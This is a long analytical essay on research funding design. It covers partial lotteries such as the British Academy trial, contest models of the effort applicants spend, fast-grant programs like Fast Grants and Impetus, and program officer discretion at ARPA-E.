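Reviewers seem better at spotting weak applications than at identifying the best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because two reviewers who each give few top scores will often give them to different applications. Choosing reviewers more carefully may not fix the problem. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, looking at areas such as reviewers' experience and expertise, and found that most of the factors linked to disagreement had small effects.

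### Noise alone doesn't justify a lottery

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two proposals, and the reviews suggest a 55% chance that A is better than B. Choosing A picks the better proposal 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Goldberg and colleagues prove more generally that if a funder has a full probability model of how review scores relate to quality, some selection rule without randomness does at least as well on average as any randomized rule.

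They think the better reason for a lottery is that funders don't have such a model. A funder may not know whether the 55% is right, because it can't tell how mistaken or prejudiced its reviewers are. If it picks A and B is better, it is certain to have chosen the worse proposal, whereas a coin toss gives the better one an even chance, whichever it is. So a lottery is a form of insurance for a funder that worries about the worst case.

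For a funder that wants only the highest average return, a lottery makes sense only if it is cheaper to run, reduces a bias, or saves applicants effort.

### Does competing for grants waste effort?

In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2019), Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom treat a grant competition as a contest in which every applicant spends effort and few win. They conclude that the effort researchers waste on proposals may be comparable to the total scientific value of the research the funder pays for.

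A simple version of the model comes from Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*. A grant is worth *v* to whoever wins it, *n* identical scientists apply, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. More effort raises a scientist's own chance but lowers everyone else's. When nobody can gain by changing their effort, each applicant spends effort costing

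*v*(*n* − 1) / *n*²

and together they spend *v*(*n* − 1) / *n*. For a grant worth $100,000 to the winner, two applicants will spend $25,000 each, or $50,000 in total. Ten applicants will spend $9,000 each, or $90,000 in total. More competition reduces each person's effort but increases the total, which approaches the full value of the grant. In a pure lottery, effort doesn't affect the odds, so nobody makes any.

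In Gross and Bergstrom's full model, scientists have ideas of differing quality and reviewers rank the proposals imperfectly. The top-ranked proposals enter a draw, and the funder pays for as many as it can afford. If the top 30% enter the draw and there is money for 10%, the competition produces as much value per award, after subtracting applicants' effort, as one that funds the top 30% outright. Applicants only have to reach the top 30%, so they work less hard than they would if the funder simply chose the top 10%. The funded ideas are weaker on average, but in this model the saved effort more than makes up for that.

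Myers replies that writing a proposal can be useful science. Applicants read the literature, collect preliminary data and refine their ideas, and they may use the results even if they lose. If their effort produces more value for society than it costs them, the contest beats the lottery. In the ten-applicant example, society has a net loss of $45,000 if each dollar of effort produces 50 cents of scientific value, and a net gain of $90,000 if it produces two dollars' worth.

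To find out which is closer to the truth, Myers studied 2,640 US professors from the survey used by Myers and Tham who expected to spend time raising money. They expected to spend about seven hours a week on it, or 15% of their working time. Those who planned more fundraising did not plan significantly less research, after adjusting for the funding they expected and other differences. By contrast, professors with 10% more teaching, administration and other duties planned about 2.6% less research. Myers takes this as a sign that fundraising and research support each other.

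The evidence is suggestive at best. Few professors answered the survey, and those who did were forecasting their own time. People with exciting ideas may also plan to spend more time on both proposals and research, a bias that Myers's adjustments may not fully remove. He also cites a survey in which scientists said that 38% of their proposal-writing time contributed directly to their scholarship. If so, cutting an hour of proposal writing also cuts 23 minutes of science. Even by the estimate least favorable to Myers, only about 12 minutes of that hour would go back to research. But if the other 62% of proposal-writing time is wasted, a funder still has good reason to shorten its forms, with or without a lottery.

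### Where chance enters

Lotteries differ mainly in how many decisions they leave to chance.

| Design | Who wins without a draw | Who enters the draw | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, then lottery | Nobody | Every application above a quality threshold | New Zealand's Explorer Grants, British Academy |
| Lottery for the second tier | The top-rated applications | The next tier down | NERC, the UK's environmental research council |
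| Lottery for close calls | Applications clearly above the funding line | Those too close to the line to separate | Swiss National Science Foundation |
| Jury plus lottery | The jury's choices | Other applications the jury judged good enough | Volkswagen Foundation |

The threshold design is the simplest, but it gives an outstanding application the same chance as one that barely passed. A funder can therefore reject a proposal that every reviewer preferred to one it funds.

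The Swiss design reduces this problem by estimating a range of plausible quality for each application. Suppose there is money for three grants. The funder ranks the applications by estimated quality and provisionally sets the line at the third-highest estimate, 4.9. An application with a range of 5.2 to 6.0 is entirely above the line and is funded, while one with a range of 3.6 to 4.4 is entirely below it and is rejected. Four others have ranges that include 4.9, so the funder draws lots among them for the two remaining grants. The draw includes more applications when reviews are noisier, and would include very few if reviewers agreed almost perfectly.

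The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! program funded unconventional ideas. A jury could choose the proposals it felt strongly about, and a lottery gave others a chance at funding.

None of these designs removes the arbitrary cutoff. In a threshold lottery, an applicant just below the threshold has no chance, so a single harsh reviewer can still decide the outcome. According to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), a tiny change to one review can, in the worst case, turn a fixed selection into a draw among all the applicants. The paper proposes the Clipped Linear Lottery, in which an application's odds rise gradually with its score, so one reviewer has less influence. But this gives applicants a more complicated rule to understand and trust.

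A funder can also look beyond the top scores without a lottery. It can ask a program officer to choose among borderline proposals, or give each reviewer a "golden ticket" that funds one proposal the rest of the panel would reject, as the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has done since 2017. Wang simulated golden tickets by picking rejected ICLR papers that had one reviewer who was unusually enthusiastic given the paper's average score. With 10% extra places, these papers did about as well as a random draw, and 7.75 percentile points worse than the papers with the highest average scores. Real reviewers might choose better than a formula does. And since Wang compared average citations, the result doesn't show whether golden tickets find more of the rare breakthroughs they are meant for.

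### The British Academy trial

The fullest evidence on what a lottery changes comes from the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Its Small Research Grants pay up to £10,000 over at most two years. In 2022, the Academy stopped ranking the good applications, and its Fellows now judge only whether each one meets a quality threshold. A lottery then chooses among those that do.

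Applications rose after the British Academy began awarding grants partly by lottery. Its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports 1,702 applications in the first two rounds, 32% more than in the year before. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports over 1,100 per round by 2025, compared with about 600 before the trial. About 60% of applicants in each round passed the threshold for entering the lottery. Award holders were based in 112 institutions, including some that had rarely or never won one of these grants. The Academy extended the trial to 2028.

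In a 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If 60% of the roughly 1,280 applications implied by that rate passed the threshold, as in earlier rounds, about 770 entered the draw and each had roughly a 32% chance of winning. At those odds, someone who passed in three rounds would have about a 68% chance of winning at least once. Applying repeatedly would not help someone who kept falling short of the threshold.

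The rise in applications complicates the argument that lotteries save effort. With applications up from 600 to 1,100, the total time spent writing them stays the same only if each takes about 45% less time, and the Academy has not reported such a reduction. Its assessors also have nearly twice as many applications to read, although each requires a simpler judgment. In the contest models, lotteries save effort by easing competition, but a popular lottery can increase competition again by attracting more applicants.

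The winners became more varied, mostly because the applicants became more varied. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13% of applicants and 11% of winners before the trial, and 19% of applicants and 17% of winners during it. If their share of winners had grown only in proportion to their share of applicants, it would have reached about 16%. The change in applicants therefore explains about five of the six percentage points, though this is a rough estimate because the figures are rounded. The share of awards going to independent researchers or to institutions outside Oxford, Cambridge and London rose less, from 85% to 87%.

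A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the lottery's effect. The Academy publicized its trial widely, which could have attracted applicants by itself, and other funding for humanities research may have become scarcer over the same years. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, tried to separate these effects with a difference-in-differences analysis. Their comparison group was the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships, which it didn't switch to a lottery.

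They estimate that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate increase among Asian and British Asian researchers. The latest rounds imply an increase of roughly 900 a year, but their estimate may be an average that includes the earlier, smaller rounds. The comparison with fellowships makes the lottery a more likely cause of the increase. But fellowships that fund years of a career attract different people from £10,000 grants, and demand for the two could have changed for different reasons. Emond also works for the Academy.

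### Smaller trials and what participants thought

NERC's lottery had weaker effects. In 2023, the council replaced two grant schemes with Pushing the Frontiers, which funds the top-rated applications and draws lots among the next tier. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) compares four rounds of the new scheme with four of the old, each with about 605 applications. White, male and non-disabled applicants did better under both systems. All three gaps were smaller under the new scheme, but none of the changes was statistically significant. NERC calculates a one-in-eight chance of seeing all three shrink if nothing had really changed.

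Part of the improvement was luck. NERC worked out which results its draws could have produced, and a typical draw would have left gaps in award rates of about 4 percentage points by sex, 12 by ethnicity and 8 by disability. The actual gaps were about 2, 9 and 7. NERC also simulated a draw among all applications that reviewers had scored as fundable, and even this would have done little to close the gaps, because they mostly reflected the scores reviewers had already given.

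*Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at the University of Leeds, which used a lottery to award part of an internal fund for improving research culture. Of 26 applications, reviewers rejected 14 and funded the six that met every criterion. The other six went into a draw with enough money for one. Because the lottery could fund only one application, the trial shows how people reacted to the idea of a lottery but very little about its results.

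Reviewers and organizers liked the lottery more than applicants did. Of the 12 applicants who answered a questionnaire, four were not at all convinced by the reasons for it, including two who had won money. Three of the 12 said the lottery had made them less keen to apply, and none said it had encouraged them. Most of the seven reviewers who replied said they had spent as much time reviewing as usual, and the rest weren't sure. The organizers needed 14 reviewers instead of 20, but they had also changed the review process in other ways.

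One reviewer noticed that each additional application admitted to the lottery would lower the others' chances. If reviewers act on this, they may reject decent applications to protect a favorite, and passing the threshold would again depend on how reviewers rank the applications.

Applicants elsewhere have been more supportive of lotteries. Wang cites a survey of applicants to New Zealand's Explorer Grants, who favored randomization by about two to one, and another in which scientists rejected pure lotteries but accepted lotteries held after peer review. The New Zealanders had chosen to apply to a scheme with a lottery, so they were probably more sympathetic than average. At Leeds, the main objection was that the outcome of careful work shouldn't depend on luck. Supporters reply that the old system also involves luck but hides it, and the Australian simulations support this.

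### More varied people, or more novel ideas?

No published trial seems to have shown that a lottery funds more novel research. The British Academy and NERC reported their applicants' ethnicity, sex, disability or institutions, but not the novelty of the proposals. Thomas and colleagues mention a wider "diversity of ideas" only as a possible result of a larger applicant pool.

A partial lottery could encourage bolder proposals by raising their chance of funding relative to safe ones. For example, a scientist might value winning a bold project three times as much as winning a safe one. If ranking gives the bold proposal a 5% chance of funding and the safe one 25%, the safe one has the higher expected value (0.25 against 0.05 × 3 = 0.15). If the funder instead holds a draw among all proposals above a threshold, each might have a 32% chance of winning. If the bold proposal has a 50% chance of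 passing the threshold and the safe one 80%, the bold one is now worth 0.5 × 0.32 × 3 = 0.48 and the safe one 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.26. The scientist should then propose the bold project, even though the reviewers are as cautious as before.

This result depends mostly on the invented numbers. Unusual proposals that reviewers rate below the threshold never enter the draw. A lottery also reduces funding for the bold proposals that the panel rated highest, which were certain to win before the switch and now have about one chance in three. Whether a lottery helps novelty therefore depends on how many unusual proposals reviewers rate as good but not outstanding, which nobody has measured for any of these schemes.

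The measurement problems described earlier make this harder to settle. *Randomisation in funding allocation* (Stafford, 2025) describes a RoRI project to agree on a standard set of outcomes for lottery trials. The draft list includes how innovative or conservative projects are, as well as application numbers, fairness and efficiency. Results have also been hard to find. RoRI's *The experimental research funders handbook* notes that funders often haven't shared detailed accounts of their experiments and the effects.

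The British Academy could look for an answer before publications appear. It has the text of proposals from before and after 2022, and could test whether the later ones are further from existing research or spread over more topics. It could then check whether any change came from which proposals were submitted or which were funded.

### How a lottery measures a funder's own grants

A lottery is a randomized experiment, so a funder that follows both winners and losers can measure the effect of its grants without the selection bias that complicates the HHMI study. In a threshold lottery, the estimate covers everyone who passed the threshold, not just applicants near a funding line.

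The sample sizes are reasonable for common outcomes. One round of the Academy's draw has about 244 winners and 530 losers. If 40% of the losers published something on their proposed topic within three years, one round would be enough, by the usual statistical conventions, to detect an increase to about 51% among the winners. Several rounds together would detect smaller effects, but the samples would still be too small to measure effects on rare breakthroughs. The Academy said it extended the trial partly because three years was too short to collect results from two-year grants. Barnett and Clarke, two of the researchers behind the Australian simulations, are working on the analysis.

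A lottery can also help a funder test its reviewers. If the funder records scores and then draws lots, it will have winners with a wide range of scores and the same award. If the higher-scored winners do no better, the scores had little predictive value. The Volkswagen Foundation's design allows a similar test because the foundation funded both the jury's choices and the lottery winners. If the grants were of similar size, any consistent difference in their results would mostly reflect the jury's judgment.

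These comparisons don't show whether a lottery is better than ranking. To find out, a funder would need to randomly split its acceptable applications in half, choose winners by ranking in one half and by lottery in the other, then compare the funded projects. This test would still miss any change in who applies, because both halves come from the same pool. To measure that, the funder would have to announce different rules for different fields or regions and compare the proposals it received.

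The funder also has to accept the result of the first draw. At Leeds, the organizers planned to redraw if the result favored a privileged group. That may be defensible, but the winners of a repeated draw are no longer a purely random sample, and the analysis would have to account for that. A funder that cares about the balance between groups can set a quota for each group before the draw, which keeps the comparison within each group fair.

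Losers' results need to be tracked as carefully as winners'. Usually only winners have to report to the funder, so a funder that relies on its own reports will miss much of what the losers did. Public databases of papers cover both groups more equally. Some losers will also find other money, as most of the applicants rejected for the Pioneer Award did. Comparing the two groups then measures what the grant adds to the funding people can get elsewhere, which is more useful to most funders than knowing its effect compared with no funding.

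## Do fast grants with little paperwork fund work that would not otherwise happen?

Fast grants get money to scientists months sooner than ordinary grants. They probably pay for some work that nobody else would have funded, but estimates of how much vary widely. In a survey by Fast Grants, the best-known program, 64% of respondents said their work would not have happened without the grant. Impetus Grants, a program it inspired, estimated that only about 27% of its first projects would not have gotten money from traditional sources. Both figures cover only winners, so neither is based on observing scientists who went without the money.

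### How Fast Grants worked

The economist Tyler Cowen, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, set up Fast Grants in April 2020, when leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on Covid research. According to the founders' 2021 article in the online magazine Future, the application form took less than 30 minutes to fill in, and they aimed to decide within 48 hours and pay a few days later.

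Applicants had to run their own laboratory or research program and already be working on Covid. The founders expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in the first week. They committed about $21 million to 127 projects within days, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. Later rounds took up to two weeks. By January 2022 the program had spent all its money, more than $50 million, on over 260 projects, according to *Quick grants from tech billionaires aim to speed up science research* (Stiffman, 2023). The grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000.

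Twenty reviewers, mostly early-career scientists from top universities and laboratories, assessed more than 6,000 applications. At least three reviewers read each winning application, but they didn't have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. The founders say each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours, which works out to four to eight minutes of reviewer time per application. Winners could move the money to any other Covid research, but had to publish their results openly and send a one-paragraph update each month.

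One grant went to SalivaDirect, a team at Yale that showed saliva tests for Covid could work as well as nasal swabs. The team had failed to get timely money from its own school of public health. The largest grant went to Edward Mills of McMaster University, who co-leads the TOGETHER trial of Covid treatments. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) reports that the trial found that fluvoxamine, a common antidepressant, cut hospital admissions by up to 30%. But the US Food and Drug Administration declined to authorize fluvoxamine for Covid in 2022, and a later large US trial, ACTIV-6, found that it didn't speed up recovery.

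The founders also say that their grants helped raise US sequencing of new virus variants about sixfold around the start of 2021. Their best guess is that they sped up some important work by perhaps six months, though they don't claim to have brought vaccines forward.

### What the winners said

Besides the 64% who said their work depended on the grant, 32% said it had sped their work up by a few months. The founders also asked about science funding in general. More than half (57%) said they spent over a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if their existing funding were unrestricted. With that freedom, 81% said they would be more ambitious, 62% would work outside their usual field, and 44% would test more hypotheses that other people think unlikely.

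The founders published these percentages without the number of respondents or the response rate. If half of the winners replied, the share of all winners whose work depended on the grant could be anywhere from 32% to 82%.

The 78% figure is about restrictions on scientists' other grants, so it supports flexible funding more than fast funding. Collison and Hsu seem to have drawn the same conclusion, since they went on to help launch the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organization that gives scientists unrestricted funding in eight-year terms.

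### Would the work have happened anyway?

The 64% figure is probably too high. The winners had just received money from the people asking the question, and may have hoped for more. They also had to be working on Covid already to apply, so many of their projects were probably under way. The founders accept that most winners might have found the money eventually.

The survey is also weak evidence of what a fast grant would add in a less urgent field, because these grants were made during an emergency. In April 2020, a scientist could reasonably say that work "wouldn't have happened" if it would have happened too late to help. In an ordinary year, a six-month delay often means that the same paper comes out six months later.

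Some individual cases are more convincing because they show why other money wasn't available. John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa, told Borthwick that he couldn't use his cancer grants to develop a Covid vaccine. He used a Fast Grant to collect preliminary data, then won a large grant from Canada's main public funder of health research. Without the Fast Grant, he would have had to apply for public money with no data.

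The obvious test is to see what happened to the more than 5,700 applicants the founders turned down. Of the rejected Pioneer Award applicants, 80% went ahead without the money. If the same share of Fast Grants winners would have done so, only about 50 of their 260 projects would have depended on the grant, compared with about 170 according to the survey, and the cost per additional project would be nearly $1 million instead of $300,000. The Pioneer figure may be too pessimistic because it comes from normal times and a different kind of applicant. But the verdict on Fast Grants depends heavily on the share of winners who would have gone ahead anyway, which nobody has measured.

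Researchers could still measure whether the grants funded work that would not otherwise have happened. The founders' software recorded reviewers' scores, so researchers could use public databases of papers and clinical trials to compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost.

### The critics

The Washington Post reported complaints in 2020 that young reviewers had favored applicants with prominent backgrounds and "flashy affiliations", according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofit groups. Several scientists, including infectious disease specialists, also doubted that such hasty review could produce well-designed studies.

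The founders say they gave no formal weight to an applicant's institution. They had expected to help scientists outside the most famous universities, but a large share of the money went to the top twenty. With a few minutes per application and little text to read, reviewers may have relied on the applicant's reputation. Or the best Covid proposals may have come from those universities.

Stiffman reports that some observers worry about a few technology billionaires steering science, and that others question whether small experiments resembling existing government programs are worth the money. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, welcomed the experimentation but said that people usually try to improve science "without good evidence" of whether their efforts work.

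### Impetus Grants and other successors

Impetus Grants began funding research on aging in 2021. Its application form was less than a page long, and it made most decisions within three weeks. Its reviewers were more experienced than those of Fast Grants. According to Fight Aging!'s *Impetus Grants for Longevity Research*, at least two of a proposal's reviewers had more than ten years in the field, and at least one was an expert on its topic. Impetus usually funds a project if one reviewer strongly supports it.

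Impetus Grants' *Results of round 1* estimates that traditional funders would not have paid for 27% of the round's projects, or about 26 of 98. Impetus had a reason to guess high, since it aims to support work that wouldn't happen otherwise. Some scientists would also have gone ahead without traditional funding, so the share of projects that would never have happened could be lower than 27%.

Impetus funded 15% of applications in its first round. In its third, it received 1,050 applications and funded 34, or about 3%, according to Impetus Grants' *Round 3* (2023). It had to reject many projects it considered scientifically sound. The British Academy saw a similar rise in applications after it switched to a lottery, so making it easier to apply seems to have increased competition in both cases.

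Students may have fared worse as competition grew. In the first round, students and PhDs had a 26% success rate, well above the average. In the third round, graduate students succeeded 2.3% of the time and professors 3.4%, although with only 34 winners the difference could easily be due to chance.

The best sign that Impetus changed what people study is that it attracted researchers who were new to aging. In the third round, 368 proposals came from laboratories that had never worked on aging, and 12 of the 34 winners were new to the field or had no earlier aging projects. Newcomers made up about 35% of both applicants and winners. Some of them may have been planning to move into aging research anyway, and a single grant doesn't show that they will stay.

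There is less evidence on results. Impetus Grants says it has spent $34 million with overheads of about 1%. Grantable, a directory of funders, credits researchers funded by Impetus with more than 200 papers, but doesn't say how many of those papers the grants paid for. Impetus also planned a special journal issue for positive and negative results, which would help get failed projects published.

ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, has been unusually open about what happened to its projects, many of which aren't scientific research. Of the first 24 projects listed in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, six sent no update in the latest round. One researcher returned the money after finding the work harder than expected, and a team building software for drug trials switched to AI safety. Alexander complains that even when a project produces a good paper, he can't easily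 tell whether it made any difference.

Asparouhova (2023), in *Early stage funding markets for science*, interviewed people who ran or received fast grants. The recipients were all enthusiastic, and several said their research wouldn't have happened without the grants. This is weak evidence, since she didn't compare them with rejected applicants, and Schmidt Futures, which supported her report, also helped pay for Fast Grants. The recipients' main complaint was that the grants were small. Federal money can take a year or more to arrive, so they had to start looking for their next grant almost as soon as they received the first.

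Small, short grants may keep scientists racing for money, which could undermine one of the aims of fast funding. Myers and Tham surveyed professors and found that longer and larger grants made scientists care less about working quickly. They took this as a sign that much of the racing in science is for money.

### Public funders under time pressure

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has made small, quick grants since 1990. Its RAPID program pays up to $200,000 for urgent research after events such as natural disasters, and staff can approve an award without outside reviewers. Asparouhova reports that RAPID spending rose from $11.5 million in 2019 to $120.1 million in 2020. Because the program already existed, NSF could respond to the pandemic without designing a new one.

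Good Science Project, an advocacy group, describes a study of RAPID's predecessor which found that one in ten of its small grants led to transformative results. That figure means little without the rate for ordinary NSF grants to similar scientists. The group also isn't a neutral judge of fast funding, because its largest donors are Collison and his brother. In 2009, NSF's director urged program officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on quick grants, but the agency has never come close to that share.

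UKRI ran a much larger emergency program. Kolarz, Rosemberg and colleagues (2023), in *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19*, studied 1,194 awards worth £501 million. In their survey, 70% of award holders said they had achieved results faster than in their earlier projects. About a quarter said delays before the decision were a major obstacle, and about a quarter said the same of delays between the decision and the start of the award.

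The pandemic probably explains some of the extra speed, since scientists had an obvious reason to hurry and governments were waiting for their results. Earlier funding also helped. Kolarz and colleagues found that almost all the awards in their case studies had benefited from past UKRI investment, in some cases over decades. A fast grant can move an experienced team onto a new problem, but it can't build that team in a few weeks.

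UKRI also let 376 existing projects, worth more than £147 million, change their scope to deal with Covid. This solved the problem that had led Cowen and Collison to start Fast Grants, and scientists did not have to compete for new money. A funder that wants to respond quickly might do best to loosen the terms of the grants it has already made.

NIH had its own temporary fast program, RADx, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* cites as a sign that the agency would be willing to adopt faster methods. But *On your marks, get set, fund! Rapid responses to the Covid-19 pandemic*, which examines seven national funders, notes that such urgent funding, much of it outside medicine, was unprecedented for many of them. Funding work quickly in a crisis doesn't show that they would do so in normal times.

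### Is a short form worth the mistakes?

Short forms attack the same wasted effort that supporters of lotteries worry about, but more directly. The amount of effort applicants spend for each dollar a funder awards is:

hours per dollar = hours per application / (success rate × size of grant)

One ACX grantee told Asparouhova that writing a conventional application took at least a month of full-time work, or about 160 hours. Suppose a funder has $10 million for 50 grants of $200,000, and would attract 250 applicants with a long form or 1,250 with a half-hour form. The funder could also start with the short form and ask 100 finalists to spend another 20 hours on a fuller proposal.

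| Application | Applicants | Total applicant hours | Hours per $1,000 awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long form | 250 | 40,000 | 4 |
| Short form | 1,250 | 625 | 0.06 |
| Short form, then a fuller proposal from finalists | 1,250 | 2,625 | 0.26 |

Even with five times as many applicants, the short form takes less than a fiftieth of the effort of the long one. Fast Grants applicants spent about 0.06 hours per $1,000 awarded, assuming that each of the 6,000 applications took half an hour. Long forms waste much less effort per dollar when grants are large. If an R01 application took 160 hours, applicants would together spend about 0.7 hours per $1,000 awarded, given the $1.7 million average award and 13% success rate of 2025.

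The time saved by a short form has to be weighed against any worse decisions it leads to. If an hour of a scientist's time is worth $100, the short form in the example saves about $3.9 million. Suppose 60% of projects chosen with the long form succeed, compared with 40% of those chosen with the short one. The long form then produces 30 successes instead of 20, and each extra success costs applicants about $390,000 in time. The funder should use the long form only if a success is worth more than that. The threshold would be lower if writing proposals is partly useful science, as Myers argues.

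Nobody knows how much a short form reduces the accuracy of grant selection. Evidence on peer-review scores suggests that reviewers can recognize weak proposals but learn little from the details that separate one good proposal from another. A short form attracts more weak applications, so it needs to include enough information for reviewers to reject them. Pages beyond that probably add little.

Funders also lose less money on mistakes when grants are small and they can decide later whether to continue. Delay does more harm when the problem is urgent. A funder can offer both speeds. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes a round open to AI safety projects in which applicants could opt in to an answer within 14 days instead of 30 to 60. The founders of Fast Grants don't recommend 48-hour decisions for everything.

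### When machines write the applications

Language models make this harder because they can draft a page of plausible text in seconds. Long forms used to discourage people who weren't serious, and reviewers could learn something about applicants from the quality of their answers. Both effects weaken when a model does the writing. Half-hour forms never discouraged many people, so their main problem is the number of applications. If easy drafting had tripled applications to Fast Grants, its reviewers would have had less than three minutes for each.

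Faster writing may not save applicants time overall either. Suppose a model cuts the long application in the example from 160 hours to 40, and four times as many people apply. Applicants still spend 40,000 hours in total, and reviewers have 1,000 proposals to read instead of 250.

NIH responded in July 2025 by announcing that, from late September, it would accept no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. It said some researchers were submitting large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI. It also said it would not regard applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own ideas. The cap is much easier to enforce than the authorship rule, because NIH can't reliably tell who wrote an application.

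A cap is also easier for NIH to enforce than for a program like Impetus. NIH's applicants mostly come through universities that vouch for them, whereas Impetus accepts students and people outside academia. An open program that limited each person to one application would have to check applicants' identities. Restricting applications to people with their own laboratories, as Fast Grants did, would solve that problem but exclude many of the newcomers whom fast grants could help most.

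Funders may also use language models to read the applications. UKRI's *Data for Metascience Successful Projects* (2025) lists a study by Mike Thelwall and colleagues on using models to reject weak applications before review, act as reviewers, or summarize other reviews. This could deal with the volume, but applicants would soon learn which applications the models score highly. A fast funder would probably be safer keeping the short form as a first filter and then talking to each finalist for 20 minutes, since a scientist who didn't think through the proposal will struggle to answer questions about it.

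## What happens when individual program officers choose the grants?

Program officers who can overrule reviewers pick a noticeably different set of projects. At ARPA-E, a US agency that funds energy technology, about half the projects in the main study would not have been funded if the agency had chosen only the best-scored proposals. Those projects did about as well as the others on early measures. But nobody tracked the high-scoring proposals that officers turned down, so we can't tell whether the officers chose better than the reviewers would have. Officers also don't always use their freedom. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) let its staff fund exploratory work without outside review from 1990 to 2006, and a 2001 assessment found that they spent about an eighth of what the rules allowed.

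### How much officers can decide

Peer review of grants started as a way to help program officers decide. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, trace it to the US Office of Naval Research in the 1940s. A grants manager who knew too little about a proposal's subject would mail the proposal to a colleague and follow up by phone. Political pressure later shifted much of the decision from staff to reviewers.

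Funders now give their staff very different amounts of power, and some combine several of the types below.

| Type of discretion | What the officer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advising on a ranked list | Suggest exceptions near the funding line | NIH institutes that used funding lines |
| Picking out of order | Choose among reviewed proposals, whatever their rank | ARPA-E |
| Choosing alone | Fund a proposal that no outside expert has reviewed | NSF's exploratory grants |
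| Managing and stopping | Change a project's budget, goals or length, or end it early | ARPA-E |

Program officers can have more power in practice than their formal role suggests. ARPA-E's program officers, called program directors, only recommend projects, and the head of the agency decides. But staff told Goldstein and Kearney that the head nearly always agrees.

### Why one person might back what a panel rejects

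A program officer who decides alone doesn't have to persuade anyone else, and avoids the averaging that hurts divisive proposals. Suppose one expert in ten sees promise in an unusual idea. If five of these experts formed a panel that decided by majority, the idea would have less than a 1% chance of funding, compared with 10% if one of them decided alone. If the applicant could approach ten officers who judged independently, there would be a 65% chance that at least one said yes.

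A bad idea that one expert in ten likes by mistake has the same odds of being funded as a good idea that one in ten likes, so this system needs officers who are good at telling good ideas from bad ones. It also depends on officers having different opinions, and those who trained in the same laboratories may make similar choices.

A program officer's prejudices also matter more than those of a single panel member. If one of five reviewers marks down applicants from unfamiliar universities by a full point, those applicants' average score falls by 0.2 points. If an officer deciding alone does the same, their score falls by the full point.

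Officers may also know things that reviewers don't. The typical ARPA-E reviewer in Goldstein and Kearney's data scored only six proposals, while the program director could see all of them. One program sought better batteries for electric cars, and its projects covered new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs that didn't use lithium. A director who wants some of each may reasonably pass over the fourth-best lithium proposal for the best one of another kind. Ranking proposals by score can't account for that kind of variety.

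### What ARPA-E's program directors chose

ARPA-E began funding projects in 2009 and copied many of its methods from DARPA, the US military's research agency. ARPA-E hires scientists and engineers for three-year terms. Each program director designs a program around a technical goal and invites short concept papers. The more promising applicants then write full proposals, which outside experts score from 1 to 5. Applicants can reply to the criticism before the director chooses. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that about 5% of concept papers led to an offer to negotiate an award.

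Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015, and identified which would have won on scores alone. For example, the battery program chose 9 of 74 proposals, so they set its hypothetical funding line at the ninth-highest score. They counted any project the program director chose from below that line as "promoted".

Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been funded if ARPA-E had strictly followed the ranking by average score. The figure would have been closer to 69% if program directors had ignored the scores, so they gave the scores some weight. An extra point on the average raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking.

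Directors favored proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly. When Goldstein and Kearney analyzed the highest and lowest scores together, an extra point on the highest score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while the lowest score had no detectable effect. Among proposals with the same average score, directors also tended to choose those that reviewers disagreed about. This tendency was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, but the preference for proposals with a high top score remained.

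Disagreement among reviewers probably explains only a small part of the ARPA-E directors' choices. In Carson and colleagues' experiment, a similar preference for proposals that reviewers disagreed about changed 5% to 10% of funding decisions, while ARPA-E's directors departed from the ranking in about half of theirs.

Reviewers scored each team's qualifications and management plan, but these scores had little or no relationship with selection once a proposal reached this stage. Selection depended instead on the scores for scientific merit and potential impact. By contrast, the reviewers in Gallo and Schmaling's experiment gave much worse scores when the lead investigator was inexperienced, a difference that may matter for newcomers.

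Directors were also more likely to fund proposals that reviewers had called "creative" than others with the same average score. But Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, and only about 2% of reviews contained "creative", so the result could easily be a fluke.

### Did the directors choose well?

The promoted projects did about as well as the others on most short-term measures when Goldstein and Kearney compared the two groups within each program, adjusting for award size and organization type. Of all 165 projects, 45% led to at least one publication, 42% to a patent application, and 32% to some commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company.

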